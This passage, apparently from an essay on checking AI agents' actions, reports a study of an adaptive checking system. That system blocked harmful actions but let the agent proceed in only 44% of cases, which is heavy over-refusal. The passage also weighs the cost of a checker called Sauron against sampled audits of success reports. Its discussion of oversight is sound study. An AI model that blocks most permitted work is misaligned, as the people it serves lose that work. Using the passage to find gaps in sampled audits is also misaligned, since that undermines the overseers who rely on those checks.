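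Wang and colleagues tested a system that chooses checks based on the agent's next action. In simulated tasks, it spent 34% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. But the system let the agent proceed in only 44% of cases, so avoiding harm involved many refusals.

The objection holds for some work. Sauron cost about $3 per run on long personal-assistant tasks with an average of 26 criteria each, which is too much for a job where a mistake would cost only a dollar. If the agent has a good audited record and mistakes are cheap to reverse, the shop can accept its success reports and audit a random sample. The sample would keep the base rate up to date and might reveal new kinds of failure.
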